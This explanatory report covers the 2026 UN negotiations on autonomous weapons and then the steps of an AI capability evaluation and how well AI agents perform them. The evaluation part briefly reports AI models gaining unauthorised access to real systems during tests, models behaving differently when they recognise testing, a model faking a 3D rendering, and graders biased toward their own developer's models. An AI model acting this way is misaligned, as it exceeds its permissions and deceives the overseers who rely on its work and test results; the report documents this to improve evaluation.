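The limits on time, area and targets are close to those that Boulanin and colleagues recommended in 2020. Read literally, the restriction to military objects would also rule out attacks on soldiers, which is what many campaigners want. But the restriction is only a recommendation, and some observers kept asking for an explicit ban on weapons that target people.

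The word "significantly" also drew criticism. Suppose the radar munition accepts slightly weaker matches each time it finds nothing. No single adjustment may be significant, but after fifty of them it could attack a fishing boat's radar. The text has no threshold for a significant change and no rule for adding up small ones.

Human Rights Watch was more concerned that the December text no longer mentions traceability or explanation. An earlier draft would have required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The December text still requires that they be able to anticipate the effects. A commander who knows from testing that a weapon hits the right target 99 times out of 100 can do that fairly well. But if she cannot find out why it missed once, she would struggle to prevent the next mistake.

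### Judgement, control and the June 2026 text

According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the chair first asked delegations in March 2025 whether human control has to be direct. In *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, Varella (2025) thought that the March session's discussions of human control were unusually good, although delegations disagreed about whether to keep the chair's phrase.

That year, Pakistan distinguished judgement about whether a target is lawful from control, which is the power to start, stop or change the attack. A person can have one without the other. A lawyer who approved the munition's list of radars six months before a strike exercised judgement but can't stop the strike. A technician who has an off switch but no information about the target has control, but no basis for deciding when to use it.

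The distinction also mattered in March 2026, when the United States proposed replacing the wording on control with "good faith human judgement and care". A commander could meet that standard by thinking carefully before launch, even with no way to intervene afterwards. According to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), many delegations rejected the proposal as too weak. Other opponents of "control" argued that the concept isn't part of existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the Group should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its wording already appears in the law.

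The version of 5 June 2026, the last before the September session at which delegations deleted more, kept both words. Sari quotes several changes besides the new exclusion in Box I. Every delegation supported changing "may" in the December text to "must", so that states "must" use autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law. The five measures became four subparagraphs, which still include the one on legal assessment by a human.

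Paragraph 12 of the June text also answered the chair's question about direct control. People must exercise human judgement and control to uphold compliance with the law, but this doesn't imply constant direct control. The appropriate level depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The 2019 principle on human-machine interaction lists the same factors, so after seven years the Group had returned to much the same formula. Several delegations complained in March that the concept was too vague and that governments understood it differently. The June text does little to resolve this, because it doesn't specify which level of control particular circumstances require.

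### Can a machine do any of the legal assessment?

Sari sees two ways to read "assessment of legal obligations by a human". It may mean that a human must be responsible for the assessment but may use machines to carry out parts of it. Or it may mean that people must make the whole assessment themselves, however good the machine is. The chair's commentary doesn't settle the matter.

The ICRC (2026) takes the stricter view that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and can't delegate this to machine processes, though it accepts that machines may do some technical tasks. Like Boulanin and colleagues, it treats the launch as the start of the attack, so the commander has to assess every possible strike beforehand. This is a large part of its case for tight limits on area and time.

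Sari objects that the law requires attackers to verify the object they are about to hit. He divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object in front of the weapon is that target. Before launching Israel's Harpy, a munition that attacks radars, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load their signatures. The Harpy then searches for signals, compares them with the stored signatures and confirms a match before it dives. The commander can't confirm the target at launch because the Harpy hasn't found a particular radar yet.

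Sari argues that if people had to carry out every part of verification, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most governments accept. He concludes that the law lets people use machines for some of the work, as long as those who plan or decide on the attack remain bound by the duty to verify. The argument is persuasive for the Harpy, which recognises a radar by the signal that makes it a target. It is less persuasive for a weapon trained on pictures to recognise artillery. Such a weapon relies on visual features that are only a proxy for the legal category, and Sari himself says this makes its decisions a less direct application of the human's judgement.

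He also points out that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the target and its surroundings. If the weapon chooses the target after launch, the weighing must also happen after launch. The user can bring a person back in, which is slow, or leave the weighing to the machine, though most experts think current AI can't do it properly. The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. That avoids the hardest judgement, but an enemy could then protect a radar by placing it next to a house.

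### A ship's gun under the five measures

Legal assessment is the only one of the December measures that gives a person a definite task in an ordinary attack. The rule on mission parameters requires a person only if the parameters will change significantly, and a self-destruct timer can satisfy the rule on deactivation. The other measures limit where the weapon may act, for how long, against what and how many times. These limits were probably easier to negotiate than a list of human tasks, because governments that disagree about who should approve a strike can still agree that the weapon should stay within a set area.

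The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, is a good test of this approach. The US Navy has used it since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has hit them, without input from the crew. Suppose a frigate is on the open sea in wartime, and the captain switches the gun to automatic for the night because he expects a missile attack.

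Under the wording of Box I, the gun looks like an autonomous weapon. The crew sets its target parameters, but this doesn't exclude it, and the captain doesn't know which missiles will come. The British government took a different view in 2018, saying that systems like the Phalanx can detect a target that fits set parameters but can't both detect and select one by their own reasoning. Governments with such guns might also use a clause in the December text that leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

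If the text does cover the gun, the captain has to make a legal assessment. Before switching the gun to automatic, he checks for airliners, friendly helicopters and fishing boats, and concludes that anything flying at his ship at the speed of a missile is a lawful target. This is enough on the looser reading. If a human must assess each target, the gun does not meet the requirement, because the crew may have only seconds between detecting a missile and being hit by it. The ICRC's approach would probably permit the gun, since the captain can foresee almost everything it might shoot at that night.

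The gun easily meets most of the limits on scale. It fires only at certain kinds of fast-moving objects, its range is short, and the captain can switch it off at dawn. A limit on the number of engagements makes less sense here. If the captain allowed four and the enemy fired five missiles, the gun would not fire at the fifth, which could sink the ship. He could set the number very high, or treat the ammunition on board as the limit, but then the rule would restrict very little.

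The gun satisfies the rule on mission parameters as long as its settings stay fixed. A newer model that widened its own definition of a threat after a near miss might not. The crew can switch the gun off, but they can't stop shells already in the air. The perimeter moves with the ship, but the captain can define it as a distance from the hull. The gun targets missiles and attacking aircraft, which are military objects.

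So, on the looser reading of legal assessment, the gun could shoot down three missiles that night and comply with all five measures without anyone having chosen or approved a target. If the frigate later docked beside a busy airport, the same measures would probably require the captain to switch the gun out of automatic mode, because he could no longer assume that anything approaching the ship was an attack.

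## What did states agree in 2026, and why did the rest stall?

The Group adopted its final report by consensus late on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session. Governments agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. They also agreed that using one lawfully requires "control and human judgement", but not on what a person must do to exercise either.

### The description in paragraph 25

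Paragraph 25 defines an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by its operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Sari, the legal scholar who traced the earlier drafts, calls this definition a mixed success.

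The chair read several understandings into the record on the afternoon before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. One was that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so the test is what a system can do. The Group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. The description therefore probably covers the frigate's gun. Its main job is to stop missiles, which have nobody aboard, but it can also shoot down an aircraft and kill the pilot.

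The chair also explained that the exclusion for attacks on a "specific group of targets" applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves, for example by picking out a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which members of it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. Sari had read the June text the same way. But the chair's explanations are not part of paragraph 25, and a government that dislikes them could dispute how much weight they carry.

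Sari worries most about the phrase "operating together". The June text referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In his example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. The new phrase is looser. The chair said it has the same meaning and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The next attack could use a different drone and launcher, so nobody could list the parts of "the weapon" in advance.

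The emphasis on capability adds to the problem. On a literal reading, an unarmed surveillance drone could count as a component because it is capable of passing a target to an autonomous launcher. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires the treaty's parties to review new weapons for legality (the campaign group takes its name from this article). Those states might now have to review the surveillance drone too, and Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

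On 3 September, a delegation from Nottingham University raised a different objection, to the draft's focus on death. The delegation argued that the draft ranked weapons that kill above those that injure people or destroy property, although the law protects civilians from death and injury and also protects their property. The main sentence of the adopted paragraph still mentions only loss of life.

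These gaps mostly affect borderline cases. Nobody could seriously use paragraph 25 to argue that the commander's radar munition isn't an autonomous weapon, though some governments might have tried to argue this in earlier years.

### A dispute about word order

The human role was harder to agree on. The chair's draft report of July 2026 kept the phrase "human judgement and control" from the June text, but during the final week he proposed changing it to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" may no longer describe "control", which could then include control by software.

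Israel had objected to the old order for some time. According to a United Nations transcript from that week, its delegate said that the old phrase, read as a single concept, strongly suggests that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. He thought people could exercise judgement through design, settings and mission planning, without continuous supervision. The United Kingdom also supported the change because it saw human mechanisms as only one kind of control that lawful use may require. Japan and Australia also agreed to the new order.

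Pakistan replied that only people set a weapon's area, duration and targets, or keep the ability to switch it off. It said a text that attached "human" only to judgement could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". The concern has some basis, since Finland's delegate said in the same meeting that a system's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort an attack when it is too late for a person to do so. Pakistan also wanted judgement to come first because people have to work out what the law requires before they can exercise control to carry it out.

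Several governments thought they had already conceded enough. Belgium recalled that "human judgement and control" was a compromise for delegations that had wanted "meaningful human control", and Norway called it a major concession. Sri Lanka feared that the paragraph's new order would reduce the human role to technical oversight, which would make it harder to hold a commander responsible for a war crime. China, which is often grouped with the opponents of regulation, also preferred the old order and said human control should be the core of the paragraph.

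Those who disliked the change could accept it if the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control, which was roughly the position of Greece, Bulgaria and Colombia. The adopted report uses the new order, and Italy's delegate later said it recognises that control may be direct or indirect. France's delegate said it reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems. That answers much of Pakistan's worry about the word order, but does not establish what someone exercising "indirect" control must be able to do.

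### Is a decision before launch enough?

The chair's proposal that week let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Pakistan objected that this made the determination a substitute for control. A commander could meet the requirement by concluding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if she could not constrain what it did next. Norway added that circumstances change. Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, so a judgement made before activation will not always be enough.

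Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. If an ambulance parks beside the radar ten minutes after the commander launches her munition, she has already met the requirement in the chair's wording, but Ireland's would seem to require that she still have some way to respond.

Singapore said this was unworkable for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop it. Norway replied that Ireland's wording doesn't demand constant control. Norway read it as requiring that a person be able to apply the result of a judgement at the moment the law requires that judgement. This reading is sensible, but it depends on when the law requires a fresh judgement, and the delegations disagreed about that too.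 Israel thought even the chair's milder wording went too far, because it could require a human determination for each use.

The United States had earlier proposed "good faith human judgement and care", but it moved closer to a middle position by accepting that people should give effect to their judgements, including through measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this and said the two sides might be closer than they believed. It said they still differed because care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act.

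Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures, such as limits on time, area and targets, were compulsory. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details vary. Israel saw them as tools to use where appropriate, and Canada and Australia also opposed making every measure compulsory. The United States thought that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and steps to limit civilian harm were always necessary, but that deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation was sometimes not feasible.

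It also wanted to replace the clearest human task in the earlier drafts, assessing legal obligations, with an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects. China wanted to delete the detail about that task, arguing that states understand their legal obligations differently. The chair kept it as a separate item in his draft of 3 September because many delegations considered it essential.

Norway praised the sentence that introduced the measures, calling it "quite clever" because it presented them as neither mandatory nor optional. That made the sentence easy to accept, but a commander reading it would not know whether she had to take any of the measures.

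### What the Group deleted

The best-known losses from the text are the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) gave particular weight to the paragraph in the July draft that covered them. Some of them had been dropped from the December 2025 text and then restored. By 3 September the chair had removed explainability. The adopted report has none of the four, and Brazil's delegate complained the following week that it had been "deprived" of them. According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances.

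When the chair presented the 3 September draft, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these words as agreed terms in humanitarian law and did not interpret them in the same way, according to the United Nations transcript. Mexico had argued the day before that the properties they describe give people the understanding they need for meaningful human control, according to another United Nations transcript. The Nottingham delegation proposed defining traceability as recording a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them, and explainability as being able to understand them. These definitions seem clear enough to work with, so a lack of definitions can't be the whole reason for the deletion. A government that accepted them might also have had to keep records that could reveal its own mistakes.

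The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He found no verb that worked and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Germany, New Zealand, Austria, Chile and several others regretted this, and Cuba said that most delegations in the room had supported the paragraph.

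Russia wanted to soften the bans themselves. On 3 September its delegate objected to "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" and proposed "must not be used", which he called a change of style. India sympathised, and wanted to bring the bans closer to the existing rules on attacks. Austria, Norway, Switzerland and others replied that a two-tier instrument needs clear prohibitions, and Switzerland noted that the CCW's preamble uses the language of prohibition. Russia's wording seems to have prevailed, since Türkiye later listed the paragraph among those using "must". The change may not matter much by itself, because Norway's delegate accepted that the two versions mean more or less the same.

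A more serious loss concerns weapons with unpredictable effects. The July draft banned using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, and the ICRC singled out this ban as important. The United States said it had technical concerns about the paragraph and thought it overlapped with others. Brazil said the final report does not properly recognise the ban. The general law of war still applies, so governments have not made such weapons lawful, but critics of a particular weapon cannot quote the draft's ban from the final report.

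Governments also failed to agree on legal reviews of modified weapons. Brazil considered this provision central because software can change a weapon's behaviour long after its first review. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Russia called the provision redundant and the United States refused to accept it. The British delegate objected more narrowly that the draft called for assessing whether the modification complied with the law, rather than whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully.

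Another draft rule barred a weapon from substantially changing its mission parameters unless a human made or authorised the change. China thought this might imply constant human control. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would break the law, because a system may update itself within limits people have already set. The United States saw practical and legal problems with the rule. Belgium wanted to tighten it. As drafted, a weapon could propose a new mission and somebody at the manufacturer could approve it, so Belgium asked that the approval come from a person operating the system.

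Governments' statements conflict on whether the adopted report kept this rule. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye gave its understanding of a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. The following week, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own parameters among the elements missing from the report. Both can be right, because after Türkiye spoke, delegates went back to the text that evening before adopting it. France's list also included legal reviews of modified weapons, and the United States separately confirmed that the Group had not reached consensus on those. Delegates therefore probably removed the rule on mission parameters late in the negotiations.

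Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, after three years of drafting. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Mexico would have liked a clearer definition of the two terms. Italy had begun with higher ambitions, but thought the remaining measures still gave the human role some concrete content.

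### Türkiye's conditions

Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of recorded understandings, which show how little a government could take the report to mean. Its delegate said the elements create no new legal obligations. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as describing duties that each state already has under its own treaties. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so joining the consensus did not mean accepting that protocol's rules or conceding that they bind everyone as customary law.

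Türkiye said that the references to human control and judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control. In its view, a weapon may act by itself within parameters that a human authorised earlier, including to navigate and protect itself. Türkiye also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

It repeated its position that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Brazil, however, supported the same report as a firm foundation for negotiating such an instrument.

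### What the review conference decided

The Group recommended that the November review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, governments said what they wanted next, according to the United Nations transcript.

| Government | What it wanted in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiations on a legally binding instrument |
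| Switzerland | Negotiations, possibly on a mix of binding and political commitments |
| France | A negotiating mandate if possible, otherwise one that everyone could accept |
| Singapore | An open mind on the mandate, but no premature treaty that the main military users would not join |
| United States | Several years of work, with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice |
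| India | More deliberation, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements |
| China | A mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus |
| Russia | Further discussion, with no new restrictions or bans |

Impatient with the talks, Panama proposed that the Group meet for no more than five days if it only received another mandate for discussion.

Many states supported a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 parties. Midway through the conference, the coalition published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The first count measured readiness to negotiate from a particular text and the second measured support for a binding instrument, so the difference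 does not show that 28 governments changed their minds in three months. On 18 November, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. A Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), says the conference decided on 20 November that the Group would keep drafting rules until 2028. The conference left the Group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

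This disappointed supporters of a treaty, though the new mandate improves on the 2023 one in one respect. The Group is now supposed to make a recommendation on legal force, a question the 2023 mandate let everyone avoid. But if the Group keeps working by consensus, a single government could block that recommendation too.

### Why the rest stalled

One explanation, which is partly right, is that human control is a hard concept. Singapore raised a real difficulty about air defence, and any rule has to work both for a gun with seconds to react and for a munition that searches for an hour. The United States said after the adoption that the Group had needed more time on how existing law applies.

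But difficulty probably slowed the talks more than it stopped them, because the delegations understood each other fairly well. By September, Norway, Pakistan, Bulgaria and the ICRC all accepted that the law does not require constant direct control, which removed critics' most common objection. Pakistan could describe its remaining disagreement with the United States in two sentences. The Group also agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon, though this too was hard, with five meanings of "identify" alone.

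Another explanation is that military powers want freedom of action. Russia came close to saying so when it said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons were beneficial, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. Israel said existing law is sufficient. China was concerned about limits on duration and area, the measures that would most directly restrict how armies use these weapons.

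Still, states' positions did not closely match their military power. China wanted human control at the centre of the text. The United States thought that saying people "can" limit a weapon's effects was too weak, and proposed adding measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack where feasible. Pakistan, a nuclear power with a large army, argued for some of the stronger wording. Ukraine, which is at war and uses drones heavily, supported most of the chair's package and opposed removing the explanation of control. Finland and Singapore, neither of them a great power, raised some of the most practical objections to Ireland's proposal. A wish for freedom of action explains Russia's position and parts of several others well, but it would not have predicted what each state argued for.

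Because the report needed consensus, a few objections were enough to block a proposal. The chair reminded delegates that there were 128 of them and that the report could contain only what they could collectively accept. Earlier agreement was also provisional, since the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 recorded it on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and reopen it in the last week, when the others most wanted to finish. Austria's complaint suggests that some governments did this. In November, Bot Mutiny reported, Russia's objection was enough to block a negotiating mandate.

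The consensus rule let a few reluctant states limit what everyone could agree on. It doesn't explain why governments objected, though, and they agreed on paragraph 25 under the same rule. A vote would have produced a stronger text, but perhaps not a more effective one. Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

Uncertainty about legal force may be the most underrated cause of the stall. Governments were choosing verbs for a text that might become a treaty, a political declaration or nothing. The clearest case is the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, which the chair said he removed because he could not find an acceptable verb. The United States wanted to take "must" out of the paragraph on legal reviews, Türkiye accepted the word only with its recorded understandings, and India asked for verbs that would not prejudge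 the nature of the instrument. Governments might have objected less to this wording if they had known the text would never bind them.

Uncertainty about the text's legal force also helped states agree. Denmark accepted imperfections partly because the elements were not binding treaty text, and Portugal said that not negotiating a treaty allowed more flexibility. If the chair had insisted on settling the legal force first, the Group might have agreed on nothing. The uncertainty also doesn't explain every disagreement. China, Israel and the United States objected to the substance of the rule on mission parameters, so changing the verbs would not have satisfied them.

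Finally, vague wording let opponents agree, which explains why the report exists more than why it has gaps. "Control and human judgement" can mean a commander with a live video feed and an abort button, or an engineer who set the limits a year earlier. Ukraine's delegate said that leaving such terms undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should choose it "with our eyes open", because some could use the gap to act against the law. The strategy worked at least as diplomacy, since Brazil and Türkiye could both agree to the report while hoping for opposite things from it.

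Vague wording could not settle every disagreement. The chair's recorded understandings made paragraph 25 more precise, and governments still adopted it. The Group deleted the references to predictability and traceability instead of finding a vaguer phrase that kept them. Delegates seem to have made a provision vaguer when each side could still read its own position into it, and deleted it when one side could not. Legal force is hard to leave vague, since a text either binds the states that join it or does not, and the Group has until 2028 to decide whether its text will be binding.

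## What steps make up an AI model evaluation, and how well can AI agents do them?

Suppose states agree to ban the release of any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help in more than half of its attempts. A developer says its new model is below the limit, and an inspectorate has to check. The inspectors build simulated networks, put a secret file on the best-protected machine in each, and count a break-in whenever the model retrieves the file.

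Even this fairly simple test takes ten steps, and each contains a choice that could change the result.

| Step | Input | Output | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what to test and what result matters | The agreement | A precise question and a threshold | What "well-defended" means |
| 2. Confirm that the model supplied is the model in use | Both models | A match or a mismatch | How far two versions may differ |
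| 3. Choose or write the tasks | The question | Simulated networks | Which networks resemble real ones |
| 4. Draw out the model's full ability | The model and practice networks | Final prompts, tools and budget | How much effort is enough |
| 5. Run the tests and keep logs | The final set-up and unseen networks | Attempts and their logs | Whether to allow internet access |
| 6. Grade the answers | Attempts and logs | A score for each attempt | What counts as success |
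| 7. Look into odd results | Scores and logs | Explanations, perhaps a new run | Which results are odd enough to pursue |
| 8. Estimate the uncertainty | Valid scores | A range around the result | How sure the inspectors must be |
| 9. Write the finding | Everything so far | A statement of fact | What to emphasise and what to qualify |
| 10. Reach the compliance judgement | The finding and the agreement | Breach or no breach | How to treat doubtful cases |

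There is no settled way to evaluate an AI model. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Much of the evidence on how well agents can do evaluations comes from related work, such as AI research, rather than from inspections.

The closest general test is probably from Epoch AI, a research group that runs evaluations and tested models on its own staff's tasks. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set an employee. They warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the job is automated, since the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. A month later,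 Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

### Deciding what to test

The inspectors first have to turn the agreement's words into something they can measure. A "well-defended" network might be one with every current security update, or one that a security team also watches around the clock. The same model could exceed the limit against the first kind and stay far below it against the second. The inspectors must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off.

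Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, work on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, and to record what they leave out. It also recommends preregistration, or approving a written plan before testing begins. This would also protect an inspectorate, because a developer couldn't then accuse it of changing the threshold after seeing the score.

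Agents seem weaker at choosing a question than at working out how to answer one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than the scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This weakness may not last, since Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research doubles every three months and already exceeds an expert baseline. An inspectorate's question is also narrower than a scholar's, because the agreement supplies most of it. An agent could usefully list twenty things "well-defended" might mean, but the list would not show which of them the states meant.

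### Confirming the model

The secure-chip fingerprint that Scher and Thiergart propose would reduce most of this step to comparing two numbers, which ordinary software can do, so no agent is needed. But if the developer corrects even a small fault after the test, the released model will have a different fingerprint, and somebody will have to decide whether the change is big enough to need a new test.

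Without fingerprints, the inspectors have to compare behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can accidentally test a degraded copy of a model. For example, the host may have stored the model's weights less precisely to save money or made a mistake in the settings, and the overall score may not show it. The Network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores. This should catch accidents, but it wouldn't catch a developer who supplied a weakened model and published scores to match. An agent could easily send the same thousand prompts to the supplied model and the public one and look for differences, which would be tedious for a person.

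### Choosing or writing the tasks

The networks must be new to the model, because a model that saw a task during training may remember the solution. Evaluators therefore like to keep tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US programme, begun in July 2026, that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Public tests have other problems too. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports on Epoch's reviews of eight benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. Epoch verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

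Inspectors will probably need new tasks often. The testing organisation METR reported in November 2026 that AI models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had AI agents write exams on work skills because writing tasks by hand is expensive.

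The best figure on how well agents write tests comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). It describes three agents for auditing models, one of which builds a test for any behaviour a researcher names, and reports that 88% of this agent's tests measured what they should. That is impressive for a first draft, but if an agent built simulated networks with the same success rate, six out of fifty would measure something else, which is enough to push a borderline score over the limit.

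Agents have also chosen poor data when nobody told them what to use. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. The original papers' authors, who graded the results, criticised these choices and rejected both of the agents' papers.

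### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model can fail a task because its instructions were unclear, it lacked a tool or it ran out of time. Evaluators call the work of removing such obstacles "elicitation". It is important when testing against a capability limit, because a dangerous model can look safe if evaluators do too little of it.

Elicitation is mostly trial and error with different prompts, tools and budgets. Evaluators who try fifty prompts and report the best score can mislead themselves, because some of that score would be luck. The Network advises dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets: a handful to explore, 70–80% to tune the set-up, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. The inspectors might build 250 networks, explore with five, tune on 195 and save 50 for the reported result.

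Tuning the set-up suits agents better than most other steps because they can try hundreds of variations and check each one against a score. This is largely an optimisation problem, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) concludes that current research agents work more like engineering optimisers than independent researchers. Kirgis and colleagues mention several evaluations in which agents beat human experts at similar tasks, such as making small language models train faster.

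But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also stopped too early. Both spent less than half of their model budget, even though they could see the balance and their instructions encouraged them to use it. An inspector's agent that stopped this early would underestimate the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so even a long search may not find its full ability. Inspectors will have to stop at some point, and they can't tell from any score whether they have tried hard enough.

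### Running the tests and keeping logs

Running the final test is mainly engineering, which agents are now good at. The Network advises starting with small trial runs and keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, what happened in its environment, and the model version and settings. Others need these records to check the result.

The hacking test is dangerous because inspectors would normally switch off the safeguards that stop the model from attacking computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models running without such safeguards gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's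 testing body, had deliberately given it internet access.

Inspectors have to decide whether to give the model internet access during the test. Real attackers have it, so a test without it may understate what the model can do. But with access, the model could look up solutions or attack a real company. An agent could check the configuration before each run, but the inspectors would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a more realistic test.

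### Grading the answers

In the example, a short program can check whether the model retrieved the file. A person or an AI agent then has to read the log to see how the model got the file, because it may have found a copy that the inspectors left behind by mistake.

Other capability limits are much harder to grade. If the agreement covered help with biological weapons, inspectors might have to judge whether a written plan would work. Evaluators increasingly give such answers to an AI grader with a rubric that lists the criteria for each score. One comparison, summarised in *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, found that an AI grader judging complex professional work agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). The experts' low agreement suggests that they were applying somewhat different standards.

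The same comparison found a bias in the grader, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and matched the experts less well when it graded OpenAI's more capable models. Hong found a similar bias at Epoch, where models preferred their own output to better human work. An inspectorate would be unwise to grade a developer's model with another model from the same developer, and it may want to use graders from several developers.

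An AI grader can also miss what an AI worker would miss. The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects agents can complete to a professional standard. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a 3D rendering faked by GPT-5.5, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model file and inspecting its geometry. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the index still relies on people to judge every project. This may change. The best agent's success rate on the same projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, and AI graders may well improve too.

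Agents outperform people in volume and consistency. An agent can grade ten thousand answers overnight without getting tired or changing its standards. But a consistent grader also repeats its mistakes, and grading more answers doesn't average them out. The Network therefore advises comparing AI grades with human ones on a representative sample.

### Looking into odd results

Suppose the model breaks into 21 of the 50 networks, or 42%, which is below the limit. An inspector thinks this is low for such a capable model and reads the logs of the failures. In nine of them, the model got partway in and then stopped because it considered the next step too dangerous, so the test measured its willingness as well as its ability.

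*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case involving testers from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations. An agent attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. When the testers read some of the logs, they found that the agent sometimes declined to carry out key steps. They then searched all the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals because models word their refusals in different ways. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method, such as having an AI read the logs.

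AI readers make it feasible to check every log. Dubois and colleagues think these readers are good at spotting explicit signs of a problem but less reliable on subtle ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends checking the AI readers' labels against those of human readers, on logs not used to develop the rubric.

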